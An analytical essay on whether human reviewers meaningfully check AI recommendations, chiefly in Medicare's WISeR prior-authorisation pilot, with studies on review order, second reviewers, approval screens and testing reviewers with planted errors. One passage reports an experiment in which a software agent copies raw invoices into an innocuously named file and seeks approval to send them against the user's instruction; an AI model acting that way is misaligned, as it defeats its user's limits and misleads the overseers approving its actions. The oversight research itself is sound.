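| | Physicians reviewed the same file | Doctors came back after a refusal |
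|---|---|---|
| The 62% | Requests the software approved at once | Requests approved on the doctor's first submission |
| The next 22% | A physician approved them before any refusal went out | A physician approved them after a resubmission or a call, perhaps with new documents |
| The last 16% | Refused after review | Still refused |
| What the gate did | Prevented refusals | Let refusals through that were later reversed |

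Of every 100 requests, 38 were not approved at first, and physicians approved 22 of those, or 58%. If they did so using the original file, physicians at the gate were approving many cases that the software couldn't. If the requesting doctors had to come back, a clinician at Cohere had already refused those 22 requests, and the refusals were later reversed.

EFF took the figures to mean that people were reversing the AI's denials, judging by Crowell & Moring's account of its complaint. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) places the physician's review "following initial non-authorization", where "non-authorization" could mean an internal step or a formal refusal. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* describes the 62% as approvals "on the first submission", and HEALTH CARE un-covered describes them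 as approvals on the physician's first try. These two descriptions suggest that the other 22% needed a second attempt.

West explains in *WISeR Online Prior Auth Process for Original Medicare Shows Promise* that in Texas, a clinician must review a request before Cohere can refuse it, and the requesting doctor may then resubmit it and ask to speak to a specialist. Physician review therefore occurs at two points, and the newspaper's figures could refer to either.

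Some evidence suggests that documents mattered. Cohere's chief medical officer expected approval rates to rise as doctors learned what to send. According to RISE's *New report*, doctors in the pilot states reported being asked for additional records and said elderly patients were making return visits only to strengthen their documentation. But this evidence doesn't show how many of the 22 requests succeeded because of a new document.

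The published accounts therefore don't show whether the reviewing physicians overruled the software or the requesting doctors improved their requests. To show which happened, Cohere or CMS would have to report whether the file for each request approved at the second stage had changed since the first stage.

Even if the file never changed, 58% wouldn't measure how often the physician catches the software's mistakes. Cohere says its software only approves, so the 38 requests may have reached her without a recommendation to deny, much as an agent might refer a doubtful case. She could approve such a request without contradicting anyone. If the file did change, both decisions may have been right, since an appeal can succeed by supplying a missing document.

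The same uncertainty affects individual cases. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, from Senator Maria Cantwell's office, describes a retired mail carrier in Washington state who needed an epidural injection. The pilot refused it, then approved it 26 days later after his doctor challenged the refusal. The senator's office blames the AI but doesn't say whether the doctor sent any new information.

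Comparisons with other programmes are also unreliable. Critics often compare the Texas figures with the 92% approval rate in Medicare Advantage, but CMS chose the services in the pilot because it considers them prone to waste and fraud. If it chose well, their approval rate should be lower. Oklahoma's 88% is a fairer comparison because the same services are reviewed there, but doctors in Oklahoma may submit better requests, and Humata may have set its software to approve more readily.

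### CMS's letters to the contractors

Between January and March 2026, CMS wrote to four of the six contractors about problems. EFF's lawsuit made the letters public in October, and Hanson summarises them and the replies.

| Contractor | State | CMS's complaint | Written reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genzeon | New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for up to 23 days | Took responsibility and said it had resolved most causes |
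| Zyter | Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Said the faults were technical and didn't affect clinical review |
| Virtix Health | Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" | None released |
| Innovaccer | Ohio | Online portal still not working after an extended deadline | None released |

Most of these failures happened before or after the clinician's decision. Zyter's reply may well be true, since its clinicians could have reviewed every file properly even if the system didn't send their letters. But the patient still has to wait when nobody sends the decision. In Washington, a doctor who gets a blank letter can't see why the request failed or which document would help. The blank letter also suggests that nobody checked it before it went out, regardless of what the clinician had read.

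Some approvals also failed to secure payment. Howie reports that one doctor in central Washington got an approval from Virtix, but the company that pays Medicare claims there refused to pay. PYMNTS reports that Medicare refused to pay for some treatments Zyter had authorised in Arizona, because the claims lacked a tracking number that often arrived days after the authorisation. These cases resemble the lost approvals in the tests of agent software.

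Only the letter to Virtix questions the refusals themselves. Over the first three months, Virtix refused more requests than it approved, and two contractors together refused more than 20,000, according to the records EFF released. Jeb Shepard of the state medical association told Howie that doctors doubted whether trained physicians were reviewing the cases, because a physician "would never make some of the denials". In a survey by the state hospital association, hospitals also complained that refusals often didn't fit the clinical criteria. Virtix acknowledged early difficulties, which it called a natural part of a pilot.

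The doctors' inference is reasonable but not conclusive. A clinician who reads the whole file may still refuse a treatment that most doctors would give, because Medicare's criteria are strict or the doctor left something out. The number of refusals is also inconclusive. At ten minutes each, 20,000 refusals would take about 3,300 hours, or six or seven clinicians working full-time for three months. Two companies could easily employ that many people, whereas Cigna would have needed well over a hundred doctors to spend ten minutes on each of its 300,000 claims. Judging whether reviewers had time to read would require CMS to publish the number of clinicians at each company and the time each spent with the file open.

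About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that it would approve every request automatically until its system was ready. Automatic approval defeats the purpose of a programme meant to stop waste, but it is a sensible way to fail because no patient receives a refusal that nobody has examined. Patients in Ohio still faced delays. In March, doctors there said in a survey that they were waiting weeks for answers, and one described patients crying at the bedside.

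### A finding on authority and a fall in treatments

In *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (May 2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, concluded that CMS's notice launching the pilot was a rule that CMS should have submitted to Congress first. GAO also found, in a passage Hanson quotes, that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain Medicare claims to the contractors.

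GAO was describing a transfer of the decision to private companies, which would have happened even if those companies used no software. Opponents of the pilot could easily misread this as a finding that machines now decide, but GAO didn't examine whether the companies' clinicians read the files. The finding does matter for accountability, because the clinician who is supposed to check the software works for the company that makes money with its help.

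The first independent measurement of the pilot's effects appeared in *JAMA* on October 26, 2026. According to HealthDay (2026), Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett used patient records from more than 2,000 hospitals and 49,000 clinics to compare the six pilot states with the rest of the country. They measured how use of the affected services changed between 2024–2025 and the first half of 2026. Beyond any change elsewhere, epidural steroid injections in the pilot states fell by 15.0% from their 2024–2025 level, and the other services fell by 19.5%.

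The comparison with other states accounts for the effects of most nationwide changes. For example, on the day the pilot began, CMS also cut what it pays for skin substitutes across the country, which would have reduced their use with or without prior authorization.

The letter doesn't establish why use fell. Neprash said the main open question is whether the missing care was "wasteful or necessary". Clinicians may have refused unnecessary injections or necessary ones. Some doctors may have stopped asking for approval, in which case no reviewer saw their cases.

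Delay alone could also explain much of the fall in injections. If every injection in the pilot states had taken place four weeks late and none had been refused, four weeks' worth would have fallen after the end of June, reducing the six-month total by about 15%. A delay of that length is plausible, since the Washington hospitals reported that procedures were taking two to six weeks longer than before. A one-off delay would reduce the numbers mainly in the early months, while refusals would continue to reduce them later, so monthly figures could help separate the two, though they wouldn't show whether the refusals were right.

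### Attempts to end the pilot

GAO had found that the notice was a rule, so Congress could use a fast procedure to overturn it. The attempt failed in the Senate in July on a party-line vote of 46 to 50, Olsen (2026) reported in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*. A month earlier, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a ban on federal spending on the pilot, but that bill stalled.

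In November 2026, the pilot was still running under a stopgap spending law due to expire on December 11. Hanson pointed out that lawmakers could use the next spending bill to stop the pilot. Democrats, who led the attempt to overturn it, were due to take control of both chambers on January 3, 2027. Without a change in the law, the pilot is scheduled to run until the end of 2031, and CMS may add services and states. Cancer treatment and air ambulances appear as possible additions in the planning documents that EFF obtained. A few weeks' delay could do far more harm to patients who need those services than to patients waiting for a spinal injection.

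### Screeners who departed from wrong scores

People in real workplaces sometimes don't follow a mistaken recommendation. The best-known example comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016, a program has shown them a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the child's risk of later being removed from home.

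Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova discovered that a technical fault had caused the program to display some wrong scores. In a study published in 2020, they calculated the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. The screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

The screeners disagreed with the program more often when its score was wrong, which is better evidence of useful review than a high override rate. They had heard the caller and could look up the family's history, so they had reasons to doubt a score that didn't fit. But the study counted a score as wrong if it differed from the corrected score, not if it misjudged the danger to the child. The screeners may also still have followed many wrong scores, even though they followed them less often than right ones.

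In 2022, Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues studied four years of decisions at the same hotline. If the program had decided alone, the rate of investigation for Black children would have been 20 percentage points higher than for white children. With the screeners' decisions, the gap was 9 points. In interviews, screeners said they considered the whole situation and allowed for information that wasn't available to the program.

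The county objected that the comparison was hypothetical because the program had never decided alone. That is a fair defence of the county, but researchers have to estimate what would have happened without a reviewer to learn what she adds. A more serious problem is that a smaller racial gap doesn't prove better judgment. Screeners who ignored the score and tossed a coin would have had no racial gap, but would have left many children in danger. The 2020 study avoids this problem because it tested whether screeners departed from the score when it was wrong.

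### Why reviewers behave differently

The hotline screeners worked under different conditions from Cigna's doctors, so they weren't necessarily more conscientious. The effect of each condition is uncertain because no study has varied them one at a time.

Review time matters most clearly when it is extremely short, since no doctor, however skilled or well-intentioned, could review a claim in 1.2 seconds. Above some minimum, more time may not help much, because a clinician with plenty of time can still read only the covering letter. For WISeR, CMS sets a three-day limit for answering a routine request. This limits how long the patient waits but doesn't set how long a clinician must spend on the file, so a contractor could meet it by hiring more clinicians or by giving each of them less time per file.

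A target for how often reviewers agree with the software causes a different problem, because it gives them a reason to follow predictions they think are wrong. If the claims about nH Predict are true, case managers would have had that reason even with plenty of time and the full record. Such a target also makes it impossible to judge the software's accuracy from how often staff agree with it, because they are trying to agree. Managers might still defend the target as a way to keep decisions consistent.

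The effect of pay is harder to see. Like any insurer, Cigna and UnitedHealth save money when they refuse to pay, while the WISeR contractors earn a fee that depends on refusals. The hotline screeners were county employees, and a missed case could mean an injured child and public blame. None of these facts shows that money changed a particular reviewer's decision. Medicare's regional contractors, who are paid only their costs, could review a sample of the same requests to show whether the fee affects decisions.

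Access to other information may explain much of the screeners' success. They had usually heard the caller's own account, which the program didn't have, before they decided how much weight to give the score. PxDx let doctors deny claims without opening the patient's file. Keller's clinician falls between the two. She can open the fax, but the agent has already processed everything in it, and she doesn't speak with Keller or Keller's doctor unless she asks to. The specialist calls in WISeR could give reviewers a source like the caller's account. At present they come only after a refusal, and doctors in Arizona reported spending more than an hour on the phone trying to arrange one, then waiting weeks for it.

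Rules about disagreement also matter, but they don't have to be lax. The hotline required a supervisor to approve some departures from the score, and screeners still made them. Explaining a departure to a supervisor takes a reviewer a few minutes, whereas the UnitedHealth employees allegedly risked dismissal. Even without a threat, questioning only the overrides may discourage them, because a tired clinician will learn that agreeing lets her move on to the next file.

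## How to make a review independent and test it

A review is independent if the evidence the reviewer saw could have led her to a different answer, and she had the means to give that answer. A clinician who reads only "two weeks found, four required" lacks the evidence, because she can't tell whether page 31 holds the physiotherapy notes. A clinician who finds the notes still lacks the means if she needs a manager's permission to authorise the injection.

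An independent review checks whether the agent's summary matches the record. A review that relies on the summary alone can only check whether the recommendation follows from it. In Keller's case the recommendation does follow, because two is less than four.

The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, found the confirming kind of review in recruitment. Employers said that hiring managers reviewed candidates' scores and chose by hand who went forward, but the regulator often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. Those managers might notice an undeserved high score, but were unlikely to notice when an undeserved low score had kept a candidate from getting the job.

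The ICO's *Human review*, a page of guidance for auditors, mostly covers what reviewers need to be independent. It calls for qualified reviewers with a manageable caseload and enough independence to influence senior managers. Keller's insurer could also require a written reason whether the reviewer agrees or overrides, so that both take the same amount of work.

### Judging before seeing the recommendation

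One way to get an independent answer is to hide the agent's recommendation until the clinician has recorded her own. The most direct test of whether this catches more errors is *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026), which randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university to three groups. Each trainee read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group answered, saw an AI recommendation and then gave a final answer. Another saw the recommendation before answering, and the third had no AI. Half the recommendations were deliberately wrong but sounded professional.

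When the advice was wrong, the odds of a fully correct answer were 1.91 times as high for trainees who had judged first. For example, if 40% of the other group's answers had been fully correct, about 56% of theirs would have been. When the advice was sound, their odds were 0.82 times as high as the other group's. That difference could be chance, but the experiment can't rule out a real drop in accuracy. At the unfavourable end of the margin of error, accuracy on sound advice would fall from, say, 80% to 71%.

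Professionals show a similar pattern. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Some saw the AI's answers alongside the image, and others saw them only after recording a provisional diagnosis. Those who judged first agreed with the AI less, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds when it disagreed with them. They took no longer but found the AI less useful. The order made little difference for life-threatening findings.

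A trial with doctors seems to favour the opposite order. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American clinicians written cases and an assistant built on GPT-4. Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who saw it second scored 82%, compared with 75% for clinicians using only conventional resources. The three-point gap between the two orders could be chance, and the trial was too small to detect a gap of less than about ten points. But clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, and that gap is less likely to be chance.

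These results are compatible because the AI in the doctors' trial scored 87% alone, so following it usually helped, whereas half of the recommendations in Yan's study were wrong. People who judge first tend to stick to their own answers, so they follow less bad advice but also miss some good advice. The overall score mostly reflects how they handle good advice, but a gate on denials exists to catch bad advice. With the costs assumed earlier for a request like Keller's, a 15-point rise in the catch rate would justify having the clinician judge first, unless doing so also led the clinician to reverse an extra 4% or more of sound denials.

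The order also matters for summaries that recommend nothing. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 shoppers a product description, followed by an AI summary of customer reviews and the reviews themselves, in either order. The summary swayed opinions more when people read it first. Negative summaries had more effect than positive ones, and people often underestimated how much the summary had influenced them. The stakes were low (one product was a dog leash), but the result supports showing the clinician Keller's fax before the agent's account of it. Reading the reviews second could still change people's minds, so a clinician who starts with the summary can still revise her view by reading the record.

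Patients may also prefer a doctor who forms an opinion before looking at the AI's output. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* reports an experiment in which people's aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the doctor in the scenario did this. This is evidence about trust and doesn't show whether the practice makes diagnoses more accurate.

The design can fail if the AI copies the clinician. In a sample of cases from the doctors' trial, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received her answer first, despite instructions to ignore it, compared with 3% when it hadn't. An insurer can avoid this by having the agent finish its recommendation before the clinician starts, and keeping that recommendation off her screen.

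Hiding the agent's recommendation achieves little if every case in the queue is a proposed denial, because the clinician can guess it. The insurer could mix in copies of requests the agent has already approved, so that the clinician no longer knows which answer to expect. Those patients would still get their approvals at once.

### Bringing in a second person

If the clinician and the agent disagree after judging separately, someone has to decide between them. Leaving it to the clinician has a drawback, because people are bad at telling when the AI is right and they are wrong. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose the hybrid confirmation tree, which works as follows:

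1. A person and an AI judge the case separately.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's advice, decides.

Berger and colleagues simulated this procedure rather than running it with live reviewers. They took ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 judgments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes, and calculated what every possible pair of people would have decided. In all ten datasets, the procedure was more accurate than people who received AI advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

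The gain came entirely from cases where the AI was right. People who had answered incorrectly switched to the AI's correct answer only 34% of the time, while the second person in the tree chose it 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the tree did about 12 points worse than people with AI advice. People who had already answered correctly rejected the AI's wrong advice 80% of the time, but the second person chose the correct answer only 47% of the time, because cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too.

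Under the tree, two people must both contradict the agent before Keller gets her injection, which is awkward for a gate meant to stop wrong denials. The table shows how different rules would handle 100 recommended denials, ten of them wrong, assuming that a clinician judging alone is right 80% of the time.

| Rule | Wrong denials corrected (of 10) | Sound denials reversed (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| First clinician's answer stands | 8 | 18 |
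| Second clinician settles disagreements | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| Same, but the second clinician backs a correct first one only 47% of the time | 3.8 | 3.6 |

The second clinician would see 26 of the 100 cases. With the costs assumed earlier and $40 per review, the first rule costs more than it saves, the second is well worth having, and the third barely covers its cost. The choice also depends on the treatment. If the clinicians' mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, as in the second row, the first rule becomes the better one once a wrong denial costs the patient more than about $10,400. An insurer could therefore use a second clinician for spinal injections but let one clinician's authorisation stand for chemotherapy.

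The second clinician should be skilled. In the data that Berger and colleagues analysed, people did better in the tree than with AI advice when the second person had average or high ability, but worse when that person was in the weakest third. The second clinician sees only the disputed cases, so an insurer can use its most experienced staff for the role.

### Showing what an approval would do

Some reviewers never form their own view because the screen shows them too little information. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this with software agents in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file called report.csv and asks permission to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks harmless, so the request seems fine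 unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

Eighty volunteers each used one of four approval screens to judge six harmful and six legitimate requests. The first, basic screen briefly described the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but connected them to state the action's consequence, for example, that an attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Reviewers still had to judge whether that broke the user's instructions.

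| Screen | Harmful requests approved (of 120) | Legitimate requests approved (of 120) | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief description | 66 | 110 | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 52 | 108 | 23 seconds |
| Full log | 39 | 105 | 39 seconds |
| Consequence statement | 29 | 103 | 33 seconds |

The consequence statement raised the catch rate to 76%, from 45% with the brief description. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, since the plain log alone accounted for 27 of the 37 harmful approvals avoided. The further ten avoided with the statement could be due to chance. Legitimate approvals also fell slightly with the log and again with the statement, so some of the added caution was misplaced. For violations that depended on a chain of steps, the statement was no better than the log, with seven wrongful approvals out of 30 for each.

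The participants were unpaid volunteers, and half the requests they saw were harmful, so professionals who rarely see a harmful request may be less alert. The consequence statements were also always correct. When Hossain and colleagues tested the program that would produce these statements, it detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported six as unknown. They call for a study of how people respond to wrong or incomplete statements, the situation Keller's clinician faces.

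Their design does include one protection that would help Keller, which is to state explicitly where evidence is missing. A note such as "Two weeks of treatment found; pages 29 to 33 unreadable" would show the clinician which pages to check. A separate program should count the unreadable pages, because an agent may not detect that it has misread one.

### Why an override rate proves little

Insurers and their regulators can count overrides easily, so they may be tempted to judge a gate by them. With p for the share of wrong recommendations, k for the catch rate and w for the share of sound ones reversed, as before,

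override rate = p·k + (1 − p)·w

One number can't determine three unknowns. In each row below, the reviewer overrides 20 of 1,000 recommended denials, or 2%.

| Reviewer and agent | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones corrected | Sound ones reversed | Wrong denials sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer, agent 2% wrong | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Reviewer who misses nine in ten, agent 20% wrong | 200 | 20 | 0 | 180 |
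| Reviewer who catches nothing, agent 2% wrong | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

A minimum override rate wouldn't help, because a clinician could meet it by reversing denials at random.

The override rate becomes more useful once the insurer knows how often its agent is wrong, because the catch rate can't exceed the override rate divided by the agent's error rate. If an audit finds that 10% of recommended denials are wrong and the clinician overrides only 2%, she is catching at most one error in five. The override rate can therefore prove that a gate is failing, but not that it works. The ICO also advises organisations to log the reasons for overrides. A specific reason, such as "Physiotherapy notes on page 31", shows that someone read the file in that case.

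### Inserting known errors

An insurer can measure the catch rate directly by putting denials it knows are wrong into the queue and counting how many the clinician signs. Anthropic's vendor ran this kind of test when it planted a dangerous command in each tester's session. The ICO lists, but doesn't require, "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as one way to check that human input is meaningful.

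The number of errors the insurer needs to insert depends on the miss rate it wants to rule out. If the clinician's true miss rate were m, her chance of catching all n inserted errors would be (1 − m)ⁿ. To rule out a miss rate of m or more with 95% confidence, the insurer needs that chance to be at most 5%, which takes roughly 3/m errors if she catches them all. If she misses even one, it takes considerably more.

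| Miss rate to rule out | Errors needed if she misses none | Errors needed if she misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

Given the results from coding agents, an insurer may well find that its clinicians miss most of the errors. It then needs an estimate of the miss rate more than a guarantee. If it inserts 100 errors and the clinicians miss 70, the true miss rate is probably between 60% and 78%.

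If a clinician reviews 60 denials a day and one in 50 is a test, she will take about ten weeks to see 59 tests. Inserting tests more often would be quicker, but frequent errors would make her more alert than usual. Pooling results from ten clinicians would take only a week, but a good average could hide one who signs every denial.

The inserted errors should also resemble the agent's real ones. A denial that names the wrong patient is easy to catch, so catching it doesn't show whether the clinician read the full record. Denials reversed on appeal without new evidence are a good source, because the agent or a reviewer actually made those mistakes. The insurer should insert some sound denials as well, to measure how often the clinician reverses them.

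No test should put a real patient's care at risk. If the insurer changed a live recommendation from approval to denial, the patient would be wrongly denied if the clinician missed the error, and treatment might be delayed even if the clinician caught it. The insurer should use closed cases with the identifying details changed, under membership numbers that belong to nobody. The program that releases letters should block all letters and requests for more information for those numbers. Otherwise, a clinician who suspects a denial is wrong may ask the doctor for the missing notes, and a real doctor's office would waste time looking for them.

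If one case in 50 is a test, tests add about 2% to the workload, and the insurer has to staff for that or real patients will wait longer. Clinicians should know that tests take place but not which cases are tests. If the insurer's first response to a missed error is to discipline the clinician, clinicians may start to reverse anything that looks like a test. If several clinicians miss the same error, that suggests a fault in the screen or the quota, and the insurer should check those first.

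### Checking real decisions

Inserted errors test only for the kinds of mistake that someone thought to insert. In a blind second review, another clinician uses the full record to decide a random sample of real cases, without seeing the agent's recommendation or the first clinician's answer. This review can reveal mistakes that nobody expected.

The sample should come from all recommended denials, including those the first clinician reversed, because signed denials alone show how many errors she missed but not how many she caught. Even then, blind review takes many cases to measure her catch rate precisely. If 10% of 300 sampled recommendations are wrong, only those 30 count toward the rate. If she corrected nine of them, her measured catch rate would be 30%, but her true rate could easily be anywhere from 17% to 48%.

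The second clinician makes mistakes too. If she misjudged 5% of the 270 sound denials, she would wrongly count 13 or 14 of them as errors, in addition to the 30 real ones. A third clinician should settle the disagreements, though sometimes only the patient's doctor can settle them. If the insurer does all this before sending the letters, the patients in the sample benefit as well.

Review times are easier to collect. Someone who reads the record should usually take longer over 40 pages than over five. If a clinician spends about 45 seconds on a file of either length, she probably isn't reading the long ones, although an experienced clinician may have good reason to be quick if she searches the file for a term such as "physiotherapy". The software can also record which pages she displayed. If she never displayed page 31, she didn't read it, but she may not have read every page she displayed,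 because anyone can scroll through a file or leave it open during lunch. Clinicians have a reason to do this once managers make review time a target.

Appeals provide some evidence of how well reviewers catch the agent's errors, if the insurer sets aside those that succeeded on new documents. When an appeal like Keller's succeeds on the original record, the agent made an error and the reviewer missed it, unless the case was a matter of judgment. Because most patients don't appeal, the insurer can use these cases to find particular failures but not to estimate the overall share of errors that reviewers catch.

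### Testing again after months of use

A gate that passes its tests in the first week may fail them in the sixth month. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 dealt with how users change through repeated exposure. They separate several effects. For example, a hypothetical clinician might catch 70% of wrong denials with no agent, 50% on her first day with one and 30% after six months.

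The drop from 70% to 50% is the immediate effect of seeing recommendations, and the further drop to 30% is habituation. If the insurer then took the agent away and she caught 60%, the ten-point drop from her original 70% would be what Wang and Baiocchi call a skilling effect. Each effect needs a different remedy. Hiding the recommendation until she has made her own judgment might reduce the immediate effect, and rotating her to other work might reduce habituation.

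To tell these effects apart, Wang and Baiocchi propose starting and withdrawing the agent at different times for different clinicians, while some clinicians always have it and others never do. While the agent is hidden, it can still record what it would have recommended. The insurer can then compare clinicians who have used the agent for six months with those who have just started, in the same week and on similar cases.

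### Whether independence removes the savings

One objection is that the insurer gains nothing from the agent if a clinician has to read all 40 pages and reach her own answer. The objection has some merit. Roy and Singh's underwriters, for example, could not have reworked every case from the beginning in the few minutes they spent on each.

The insurer can keep independent review for denials and still save most of the reviewing time. Suppose it receives 1,000 requests and each takes 15 minutes to review by hand, for a total of 250 hours. If the agent approves 900 on its own, independent review of the other 100 takes 25 hours. Having a second clinician review 26 disagreements adds 6.5 hours, and mixing in copies of 50 approved requests adds 12.5. The total is 44 hours, which saves 82% of the work. Replacing these reviews with two-minute checks of the agent's summary would raise the saving to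 about 99%, but only because reviewers would no longer read the files of the people the insurer refuses.

Judging a case before seeing the recommendation needn't take longer than looking at the evidence and the recommendation together. It added no time for the veterinary radiologists. The doctors who judged first took about a minute longer on cases that lasted more than ten minutes, a difference that could be due to chance. When Everett and colleagues excluded participants who hadn't followed the instructions, the difference grew to a minute and a half and was no longer easily explained by chance. Most of the time needed for an independent judgment is spent reading the record, which state laws such as California's arguably require anyway.

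An insurer that won't pay for independent review of every denial could use it on a random sample. If a clinician independently reviews one denial in ten, the other nine patients get only the quick check, so the sample protects them only if the insurer acts on the errors found. The insurer should decide in advance what error rate will make it stop the agent and reopen the denials it has already sent.
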